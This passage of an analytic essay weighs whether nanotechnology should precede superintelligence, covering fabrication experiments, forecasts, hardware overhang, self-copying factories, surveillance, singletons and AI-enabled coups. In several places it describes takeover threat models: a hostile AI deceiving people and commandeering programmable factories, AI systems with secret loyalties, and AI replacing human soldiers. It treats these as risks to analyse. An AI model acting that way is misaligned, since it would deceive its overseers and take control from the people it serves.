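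Silicon atoms were harder. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed a molecule carrying two carbon atoms against bare silicon. It left the carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, but often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which is roughly what Smalley would have predicted. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

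Drexler was right that chemists can get the reaction they want by changing the conditions, but Smalley may still be right that the list of reactions is short. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms. Errors accumulate as these steps are combined. In one sequence, Cowie and colleagues built two neighbouring chains of four carbon atoms in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so all four would succeed together about 70% of the time. Each molecular tool also adds its carbon only once, and chemists have to make the tools by ordinary methods. Nobody has yet used this technique to build a working machine part.

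AI seems to have contributed little to these experiments. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning only as one possible way to compare microscope images. Better calculations wouldn't necessarily have replaced the laboratory work. Either of two bonds might break when the carbon molecule pulls away, and their calculated strengths differ by less than 1%, which is too close to predict the result with confidence. A superintelligence would calculate better, but it might still need a lot of experiments, which is a reason to doubt that it could develop nanotechnology in a week.

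AI has helped more with Drexler's preferred route, which starts with proteins and DNA that fold themselves into useful shapes. He hopes to use these soft machines to build harder ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the physicist Richard Jones also thought the soft route more promising. Jones saw no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones, but he couldn't rule it out.

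### What the assessments say

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by the US Congress, was inconclusive. Its committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to shaping silicon at the scale of atoms. If the smallest features that chipmakers could mass-produce kept halving every five years, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years. But the committee thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of Drexler's factories. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which also analysed machines that nobody could build at the time.

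That comparison is more favorable than it may sound, because people did eventually build the rockets. The committee recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. The Canadian results come from experiments of this kind and provide some real error rates, but almost no evidence about how fast or efficient a whole factory would be.

Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus in 2015. Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer. The decade has passed, but the large, coordinated programme Drexler wanted never happened, so their estimate hasn't really been tested.

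The most detailed forecast is by Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, who calls the numbers very rough guesses:

- The chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all is between 20% and 70%.
- If it is possible, there is an even chance that it arrives by 2110.
- The chance that it arrives by 2040, without AI first transforming the world as much as the industrial revolution did, is 1–2%.
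- The chance that it arrives by 2040 after such an AI is about 3%.

Snodin got the last figure by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it in time. The 16% now looks much too low. If we raise it to 90% and keep the other two figures, the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 after transformative AI rises to 18%. The chance of getting nanotechnology first should fall, because there is less time before AI arrives. By this reasoning, if nanotechnology arrives in the next fifteen years, AI will very probably be the reason.

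### How good the computers would be

Anyone who wants nanotechnology first still has to consider how people would use it. In this part of his book, Bostrom worried most that it would lead to better computer hardware. Drexler's logic gates are tiny rods that slide past and block each other, a little like the parts of a lock. The table compares Drexler's estimates with Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025.

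| | Drexler's estimate | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Work per second per watt | 10¹⁶ instructions | About 2 × 10¹² arithmetic operations |
| Cycles per second | About 1 billion | About 2 billion |
| Size | 10 cubic nanometres per logic gate | Roughly 8,000 square nanometres of chip per transistor |

The rods wouldn't move any faster than today's chips switch. The advantages are that they use much less energy and that engineers could stack them in three dimensions. An instruction and an arithmetic operation aren't quite the same thing, but on these figures Drexler's computer does over 4,000 times as much work for the same electricity. His numbers also imply that a computer the size of a sugar cube, using 100 kilowatts, could match more than 400,000 of Nvidia's chips. (It would need extraordinary cooling, which he also designed.)

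The estimates could be far too optimistic. The estimated energy per gate is below the physical minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature, so the computer would have to avoid erasing most of its intermediate results. Programmers know how to do this in theory, but no data centre uses the method.

Ordinary chips have also become much more efficient. A good desktop processor in 1992 ran around ten million instructions per second per watt, so Drexler's computer would have been about a billion times more efficient. Nanotechnology would still be a great improvement, but a much smaller one than it would have been when people started worrying about it.

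### Earlier AI

Bostrom's first concern in chapter 14 was that faster computers would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to solve the control problem. He was right that computing matters. Companies built powerful AI on silicon chips, partly by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

We can judge how much a 4,000-fold improvement would add by comparing it with current growth. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest language models was growing by four to five times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If we take 4.5 for the first number and multiply the two, "effective" computing grows 13.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a little under three-fifths of that growth comes from computing and the rest from algorithms.

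At those rates, a sudden 4,000-fold improvement in hardware would equal about five and a half years of growth in training computation, or a little over three years of progress from computing and algorithms combined. Even a jump this large wouldn't make a distant technology immediate. These estimates depend on AI companies having enough data and good enough methods to use the extra computing.

Computing and algorithms are harder to separate than these numbers suggest. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the sources of the gains from algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing, so someone with only a small computer would have gained much less from it. Better hardware can therefore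 make existing ideas more valuable, and counting the two separately may understate computing's contribution.

Economists also disagree about whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading AI companies in 2025 and got opposite answers from two reasonable economic models. In one, researchers and computing substitute for each other fairly easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on the largest AI systems, they hardly substitute at all. If the second model is right, a shortage of hardware will limit even an AI that does its own research, and nanotechnology would remove that limit.

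### Less skill and more brute force

Better hardware can also make up for worse programming. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with a graph of hardware against software, where a curve connects the combinations that play Go equally well. These range from a brilliant program on a modest computer to a crude program on an enormous one. Bostrom feared that cheap computing would let less skilled people build a superintelligence, and that they would be less likely to control it.

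Building the best AI has so far taken more and more skill and money, but it gets much easier to repeat what the leaders did a few years earlier. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced in 2019, in a day on one rented machine for $672. Nanotechnology would shorten the delay between the leaders and everybody else. That would be dangerous if only a careful team could control the first superintelligence, because careless teams could soon build their own.

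A related fear is that people with a lot of computing power will use brute force, trying huge numbers of designs and keeping whatever works. They might end up with a system that nobody understands. Today's AI models are already rather like this, so nanotechnology would probably only take the existing trend further.

A further step would be to simulate evolution. Bostrom estimated in chapter 2 that a year-long rerun of the evolution of nervous systems would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even at Drexler's efficiency, the lowest figure would require about fifty times as much power as humanity now uses. Nanotechnology therefore wouldn't make brute force practical, though people could take shortcuts that evolution didn't.

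### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there is already much more computing power than an AI design needs. Suppose researchers discover how to build a human-level AI researcher, and the largest data centre can run a thousand copies of it. With nanotechnological computers, a data centre using the same electricity could run four million. The same discovery would then change the world much more abruptly.

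Bostrom thought this would be dangerous for three main reasons. People would have less time to notice problems and respond. It would be harder to contain an AI by limiting its access to computers, since it would need only a few. And small projects would find it easier to compete with large ones, which he thought were more likely to take safety seriously. He conceded in a note that a small project might be the better winner if control is extremely difficult and the most talented team happens to be small.

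The largest overhang hasn't appeared. AI companies use nearly all the advanced chips they can buy, so each new method has been limited by a shortage of computing power soon after its invention. Capability has grown fast, but in many steps. A smaller overhang exists because the computers that train a model can then run a great many copies of it.

Small projects haven't caught up with the largest ones either. The cost of computing has kept the leading group small, and this gives governments a short list of companies to regulate. Cheap nanotechnological computers would end that advantage. (A large company could buy better computers too, so it might keep its lead. But regulators would have to worry about everyone who had enough computing to be dangerous, whether or not they were ahead.)

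Overhang is a particular problem for anyone who wants nanotechnology first, because people would now have to hold AI back while nanotechnology caught up. If governments restricted AI training but let hardware improve, the pause would get harder to enforce every year. When the pause ended or somebody broke it, developers could use decades of hardware progress at once. Governments could restrict computers as well, but they would then be restricting one of the main products of nanotechnology.

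### The possible benefit of a faster takeoff

Bostrom argued that if AI went from roughly human to vastly superhuman very quickly, the leading project would be more likely to finish before anyone else was close, and could then form a singleton. He thought this advantage might be worth some extra danger during the transition if managing the world afterwards would otherwise be very hard.

For *s′*, this helps only if the leading project controls its superintelligence and governs reasonably well. The overhang makes both less likely by giving the project less time. It also helps smaller competitors, which makes a singleton less likely. So this would help in some scenarios, but I wouldn't count on it.

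Bostrom opposed faster hardware partly because he thought the yearly risk from everything other than AI was low. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei disagrees that this risk is low, citing the "Great Filter", which gives another possible reason to welcome faster hardware. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step from a lifeless planet to a visible civilisation must be very hard. A runaway superintelligence would probably spread through space as visibly as its makers would have, so if the hard step is still ahead of us, it is probably something other than AI and may well come before AI.

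That would be a reason to hurry. But the hard step could equally be behind us, for instance if life rarely begins. One commenter pointed out that an AI could destroy everyone on Earth and then never leave the planet. The argument makes Bostrom's low estimate of other risks less certain, but it doesn't show that faster computers would help people escape any particular risk.

### Factories that make factories

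Nanotechnology would also change how quickly people can make things. *Nanosystems* includes production systems that can double themselves in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Snodin uses a much lower standard, in which a kilogram of machinery makes a kilogram of products in three days. The table starts with a one-kilogram factory that makes only more factories.

| Doublings | Total mass | Time at Drexler's speed | Time at Snodin's speed |
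|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 28 hours | 30 days |
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 2.3 days | 60 days |
| 30 | 1 million tonnes | 3.5 days | 90 days |

Even the slower factory grows from a kilogram to a million tonnes in three months, so the starting size hardly matters. A small group with one working factory could soon have a great many.

Growth like this would run into limits. Suppose each kilogram takes 50 megajoules to make, about the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. At Drexler's speed, the thirtieth doubling would use about three-quarters of the output of all the world's power stations. At the slower speed, it would still use about 100 gigawatts. The factories could build solar panels to power themselves, but they would need land, raw materials and permission to build.

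A shortage of workers would also limit how much cheap machines could increase the economy's total output. In the simplest textbook model, machines and buildings earn about a third of all income and workers earn the rest. If the quantity of machines and buildings grows a thousandfold while the number of workers stays the same, output grows only tenfold, because there aren't enough people to use everything. That would still be an extraordinary change. But for the economy to keep doubling as fast as the factories do, machines would have to do nearly all the work that people do now, including design and management, which would take very capable AI.

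Cheap factories could also make a superintelligence more dangerous in a more direct way. At present, an AI that turned against people would depend on them to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Until it had its own robots, it might have to wait, or persuade or deceive people. If programmable factories that could build almost anything from a data file were widespread, the AI could take over some of them and skip this stage. People would then have less time to notice the problem and less bargaining power once they did.

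### Does faster growth make AI more dangerous?

People disagree about whether much faster economic growth from nanotechnology would raise the risk from AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower growth would be safer. He thought that work on making AI Friendly consists largely of ideas that build on each other, so adding people doesn't speed it up much. Work on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many teams and benefits more from extra computers. Growth supplies more people and computers but not more years to think, so in his view it favours the dangerous work of making AI powerful.

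Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* argues that Yudkowsky has this backwards. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a year, and so in a career. One person can then do work that would have needed several, and will remember the earlier steps when starting on the later ones. Grace thinks this should help most with problems that are hard to divide up.

Grace's argument depends on where the growth comes from. Better software might help a control researcher think through twice as many ideas in a year, but a cheaper factory wouldn't. Nanotechnology would bring growth mostly through cheap goods and computers, so Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger here. His argument is weaker than it was in 2013, though, because control researchers now run many experiments of their own and would also benefit from cheaper computing.

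In his 2014 essay *On Progress and Prosperity*, Christiano argued that the speed of general progress matters much less to the distant future than people tend to assume, because faster progress mostly makes the same good and bad events happen sooner. He thought that changing the direction of progress matters more, for example by improving safety relative to everything else. This is close to Bostrom's case for differential technological development, and it suggests that neither Yudkowsky nor Grace has identified a very large effect.

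The world economy has grown by about 3% a year while spending on AI has multiplied, because investors moved money into AI from other things. A richer world would have more money to move, but the share that went to AI, and the share of that spent on safety, would probably matter more than the total.

### When AI builds the factories

All of these effects assume that nanotechnology comes first and then changes AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe the opposite sequence in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which AI transforms manufacturing in three stages:

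1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to do and how to do it better. This might raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year.
3. AI develops nanotechnology, and tiny machines eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The third stage is the most speculative. Davidson and Hadshar base it partly on the fact that some organisms copy themselves in days or less, and partly on the tendency of industries to get more efficient as they produce more. Neither shows that engineers can build Drexler's factories. But the first two stages need no new physics and would already give people much of the cheap capital that Bostrom associated with nanotechnology.

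Snodin considers both the possibility that nanotechnology brings AI sooner by providing better computers and the possibility that AI brings nanotechnology soon after AI arrives. The second now looks much more likely. In that case none of the effects on *s′* would occur, because superintelligence would already exist.

### Which way each effect pushes the risk

For anyone who would still put nanotechnology first, these are my best guesses about how each effect would change *s′*.

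| Effect of nanotechnology | Change in *s′* | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes sooner after nanotechnology | Up | Fairly high |
| Less skilled and smaller projects can build it | Up | Fairly high |
| Developers rely more on brute force | Up, slightly | Low, since they already do |
| A hardware overhang makes the change more abrupt | Up | Fairly high, especially after a long pause |
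| A singleton becomes more likely | Down, if people control it | Low |
| Control researchers get more computing | Down | Low |
| A hostile AI finds cheap factories ready to use | Up | Moderate |
| The economy grows faster | Unclear | Low |

The direction of these effects is easier to judge than their size, which depends on whether Drexler's numbers are roughly right. If nanotechnology turned out to be slow, expensive or limited to a few materials, most of the effects would be small. But it would also be less dangerous, and governments would have less reason to build new institutions to deal with it.

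The footstool argument would be much harder to defend if nanotechnology modestly increased the risk from superintelligence. In the first case of the earlier calculation, better institutions had to cut that risk by 11%, from 30% to 26.7%. If better computers and cheap factories first raised it to 35%, the institutions would have to cut it by 24% to reach the same 26.7%.

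## What nanotechnology would do to surveillance and the concentration of power

Nanotechnology would probably make superintelligence more dangerous by providing better computers and cheap factories, but its political effects might make superintelligence safer. Governments that could see what everyone was building might be able to enforce a limit on AI, and if one authority ran the world, nobody would have to race to build it. But surveillance and world government could also produce a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

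### What tiny sensors could observe

States already watch people through phones, street cameras and bank records. But people can leave their phones at home, and most cameras are in public places. With nanotechnology, a state could scatter sensors the size of dust grains through homes, laboratories and foreign military bases. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, expects even ordinary nanotechnology to provide cheap detectors for chemical and biological weapons.

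Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which limits the detail a very small camera can capture, however well it is engineered. From a metre away, a lens a tenth of a millimetre wide can't separate details less than about 6 millimetres apart. A camera with that lens could count the people in a room, but it would have to be within several centimetres of a page to read ordinary print. A sensor that small also has little room for a battery or an aerial, so it would need larger devices nearby to relay its recordings.

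Somebody also has to make sense of the recordings. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and perhaps 190,000 informers, roughly one for every 60 people, and the regime still fell. AI can now analyze audio and video continuously, so it may do more for surveillance than smaller sensors would.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes what much better surveillance could do for a state, whatever technology provides it. Police could catch terrorists while they were still preparing an attack, and governments might find it easier to verify that others were keeping to an arms treaty. But a despotic government could detect every attempt at rebellion, and might then rule permanently. Bostrom isn't confident that relations between countries would improve. He points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax and conscript their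 own people.

Sensors that verify a treaty can also help an attacker. Countries with nuclear weapons feel fairly safe from a surprise attack partly because no enemy can find all their submarines. In his 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the American physicist Mark Gubrud predicted that swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine in the sea. Altmann thinks small battlefield sensors could make war more likely, and would ban those smaller than several centimetres. It's hard to see how inspectors could enforce that ban without tiny sensors of their own.

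### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have never drawn one to luck rather than careful policy. They can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

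His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
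- People have very different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

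A technology could devastate the world in four ways:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Many people gain from doing slight damage, and it adds up | A much worse form of global warming |
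| 0 | People take ordinary care, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Nanotechnology could be a type 1 danger if anybody with a desktop factory could print weapons. Bostrom lists it under type 2a, as a possible source of weapons that would give an advantage to whoever strikes first. He also puts a race to build superintelligence under type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival.

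Changing people's motives would reduce the type 1 risk surprisingly little. Suppose a new weapon would devastate the world if enough people wanted to misuse it, and that the threshold could be anywhere from one person to ten thousand, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers helps only if the threshold lies between the new number and the old one. That interval is about 0.3 of a power of ten, out of a possible range of four, so the risk falls by only about 7.5%. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% or 10%.

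He therefore considers two stronger remedies. Preventive policing, the main protection against type 1, would stop individuals before they could act. Global governance, the main protection against type 2a, would make states cooperate. Some dangers would require both. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to police its own population, and somebody would have to compel the countries that refused.

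Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. Everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers look at anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. False alarms would be a bigger problem than the cost, because if the software wrongly flagged each person once in ten years, officers would have to check more than two million false alarms every day.

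A system like this would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took power. To reduce that danger, the system could require several independent bodies to approve any release of information, and release only what an investigator needed.

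*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates why a warning might come late. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use the oxygen, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to worry until they understood the chemistry, and by then they would also know how to start the fire. Nielsen hopes to find protections that keep most of the benefits of a liberal society, including a form of surveillance that people could prove was beneficial.

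### Could a tyranny last forever?

Totalitarian governments have tended not to last. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the website Econlib (2005), blames the problem of succession. Stalin and Mao died of natural causes, and the leaders who followed them were much less extreme. Caplan thinks that contact with freer countries demoralises a dictator's potential successors. A regime could isolate them, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore worries most about world government and about any technology that solves the problem of succession, such as a treatment for ageing that kept a dictator alive.

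On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He was summarising his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the overall risk much lower. It points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home and social change.

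North Korea doesn't fit Caplan's theory very well. The regime has passed power from father to son twice while bordering a much freer country. It has fallen far behind that neighbor, as Caplan would expect. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, puts its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but notes that nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. If powerful weapons can protect a poor tyranny, competition from freer countries may not be enough to bring it down. Cheap nanotechnological weapons could protect more regimes in this way, even without a world government.

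*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that the kind of government Bostrom describes would raise existential risk overall. States have carried out most of the worst massacres in history. A world government that had to keep control for centuries would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back any technology that might create a rival. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons and an AI that watches everyone and can send armed police. Interest groups could capture it, as they capture ordinary governments, and no other country would be left to show that a different system worked better. The essay argues instead for fast, widespread research to discover an antidote to each danger.

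One reader replied that the essay misdescribes Bostrom, who discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government himself. That's fair, since Bostrom says only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger government, which other considerations could outweigh. But the essay is right that he spends much more time on what such a government could prevent than on the harm it might do. The essay's own remedy also has a weakness, because an antidote has to arrive in time and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

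Caplan's numbers allow a rough comparison of the two dangers, if we count a permanent tyranny as equal to extinction. A single world government would add about 25 percentage points of risk. If everything else carried an existential risk of 0.01% a year, the total over a thousand years would be about 10%, so world government would raise the overall risk even if it removed all of that 10%. At 0.1% a year, the total would be about 63%, and world government would reduce the overall risk if it removed more than about three-tenths of the yearly risk. People who disagree about world government may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the world is without one.

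### Verifying limits on AI

Governments can do a fair amount to enforce a limit on AI without nanotechnology, though its sensors might help if it came first. The largest AI data centres each use about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as several hundred thousand homes, and their power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite pictures. Their chips come from very few factories, so inspectors could track the chips from the time they are made.

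Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that a permitted training run had produced the snapshots. In 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty under which countries would have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

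Nanotechnological computers would make all of this much harder. The table uses Drexler's estimates from *Nanosystems*, which may be far too optimistic.

| Computing power | With today's chips | With Drexler's computers |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest data centres | 1 gigawatt | About 250 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses |
| The limit in MIRI's draft treaty | About 11 kilowatts, in two or more large servers | Less than 2 watts, in a device the size of a grain of sand |

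Satellites wouldn't notice computers that used only as much electricity as a supermarket, and inspectors couldn't search the world for computers the size of grains of sand. Inspectors also couldn't rely on tracking computers from a few large factories if people could make their own on a desk. Governments could require every desktop factory to block the production of powerful computers, but a single unrestricted factory could make more unrestricted factories.

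Tiny sensors would help only partly. A sensor could find a hidden computer without detecting what program it was running, so governments would have to watch the programmers. Bostrom notes that the authorities in his panopticon wouldn't need to break codes, because they could see everything people typed. Governments can now enforce an agreement by inspecting large buildings, but they would then have to watch nearly everyone who owned a computer.

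This method of verification may not last even without nanotechnology. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, then after a ten-year halt developers would need only about one 59,000th as much, and could use a much smaller building. A lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to observe than a data centre. Nanotechnology would make verification harder still, probably by more than its sensors would help, so governments that want to limit AI have a much better chance while the computers are still large.

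### How nanotechnology could produce a singleton

Governments wouldn't need to verify each other's promises if a single authority made the decisions. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls such an authority a singleton and explains that it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and would control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Most decisions could still be local, as they are in a liberal country today.

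Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands to cities, nations and international alliances. Assadi considers the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Nanotechnology could change that in three ways.

One way nanotechnology could concentrate power is by giving a country a decisive military lead. Suppose two countries have factories that double in number every three days, the slower of the speeds considered earlier. A country that started thirty days before its rival would have about a thousand times as many factories until it began to run out of materials or energy. With that lead, it could disarm the rival and stop anyone else from catching up.

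Gubrud doubted that any country would get so far ahead. Many countries do the underlying research, and catching up costs much less than being first, so he expected a lead of a few years at most. The leader might also hesitate to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after the Second World War, but didn't use them to take over the world. Politicians in a democracy would probably be even more reluctant to attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

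Governments might instead create a singleton by treaty, out of fear. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars, and that another terrible war could increase support for something stronger. Gubrud wanted a shared system of international security that let countries make their own local laws. Altmann thought that preventing misuse would eventually require very intense inspections and international criminal law. But fear wasn't enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted, and a treaty that countries can leave during a crisis doesn't create a singleton.

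The third route is to control production. In 2003 Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed desktop factories that would make only approved products. Whoever approved the products could let people make food and medicine but not weapons, and could threaten to cut off a disobedient country. Gubrud also expected countries without the technology to depend on those that had it, and possibly to make political concessions in return. But the monopoly could end if someone stole a single unrestricted factory.

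### Why rivals might go to war instead

Gubrud thought several countries would probably develop nanotechnology at about the same time, and that mutual threats wouldn't keep the peace between them as they have between nuclear powers.

First, each country would be afraid to start building weapons late. Gubrud imagined factories that doubled in number every fifteen minutes, so a country that hesitated for an hour would have a sixteenth as many as its rival. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that fell a month behind in building missiles was in no immediate danger.

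The second is that whoever attacked first would have a large advantage. Small weapons from both sides would be mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit, often very close to each other. One side could order all its weapons to strike at the same moment, which would destroy many of the other side's before they could respond. Shorter distances between the weapons would leave less time to react.

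In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the technology think tank IEET, Treder adds an economic reason. Countries that can make everything they need have less reason to trade, and so to stay on good terms. In their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he and Phoenix argue that a nanotechnology arms race would be less stable than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons are hard to build and have few peaceful uses. The factories that made nanotechnological weapons would also make furniture and solar panels, so inspectors couldn't count them as they count missiles.

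How far a late starter falls behind depends heavily on how fast the factories double. If they took three days to double instead of fifteen minutes, a country that started a day late would be behind by only about a fifth. That would still be alarming, but diplomats would have some time to negotiate. Trade is an unreliable protection against war, since Europe's great powers traded heavily with each other before the First World War.

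Other reviewers have been more cautious. HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2008), a Dutch review of 59 studies, forecast that new weapons would make many old ones obsolete but found it unclear whether an arms race would follow. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the class of weapons predicted to change world politics had not yet appeared.

Gubrud's paper also contains an argument for putting nanotechnology first. He thought the worst case was for nanotechnology to arrive when advanced AI already existed, because AI would turn the first breakthrough into a full arsenal too quickly for anyone to control. If nanotechnology came early, people would have longer to get used to machines that copy themselves. The argument is strong if rival countries each have advanced AI when nanotechnology arrives, but much weaker if a single superintelligence is under control and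 can prevent the arms race.

### A singleton before superintelligence

If the world avoided a war and formed a singleton through nanotechnology, superintelligence might be much safer. Nobody would be racing to build it, and the singleton could spend a century on the control problem if necessary. The singleton could also stop small groups from building their own superintelligence, although the computers would be easy to hide.

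Such a government might not wait patiently to build superintelligence. Its rulers would age like everyone else and might want superintelligence to save their own lives. Factions within the government could also race each other in secret. A government whose power depended on nobody inventing anything new might instead never build superintelligence, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

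The greatest danger is that bad values would become permanent. A badly run country can lose a war, lose its people to emigration, or copy a neighbour that is doing better, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton last forever, and superintelligence would make this easier. Assadi explains that an AI could preserve complicated goals exactly, copy itself, never age, and return to an earlier version if its goals began to drift. A human dictator who controlled such a system would no longer face the problem of succession that Caplan describes.

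The earlier calculation can include this risk. In its first case, superintelligence carries a 30% risk if it comes first, and developing nanotechnology first is safer only if doing so cuts that risk below 26.7%. If nanotechnology always led to a singleton careful enough to cut the risk of losing control of superintelligence to 5%, this order would be safer as long as the chance of permanent tyranny under the singleton was below about 23%. If a singleton formed only half the time, and the risk otherwise stayed at 30%, the limit would be about 19%. Caplan's figure for a world with one government is 25%, so on these numbers the singleton would do slightly more harm than good.

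Caplan's guess isn't precise enough to settle the matter. A democratic federation would also be much less likely than a conqueror to become a tyranny. Developing superintelligence first doesn't avoid the problem, because the people who control it could form a singleton. They would have had less time to agree on how to govern, though they wouldn't have had to survive a nanotechnological arms race.

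### AI as the likelier route to power

When Bostrom wrote about singletons in 2005, he named both AI and molecular nanotechnology as technologies that could give somebody a decisive lead. AI is now far ahead of nanotechnology and could concentrate power without it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could help someone seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later used everywhere, or keep the most capable AI for a small group and use it to plan a takeover. Gubrud described part of this in 1997, when he warned that AI could run a whole war machine "without delay or resistance".

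In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei worried that somebody could combine AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons to take over a country or the world. He included AI companies among the groups that might do this.

A country could also get ahead through economic growth. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. If a country with 15% today used AI and robots to double its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 95% of the world's output in about seven years. Doubling that fast would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't require machines that work atom by atom.

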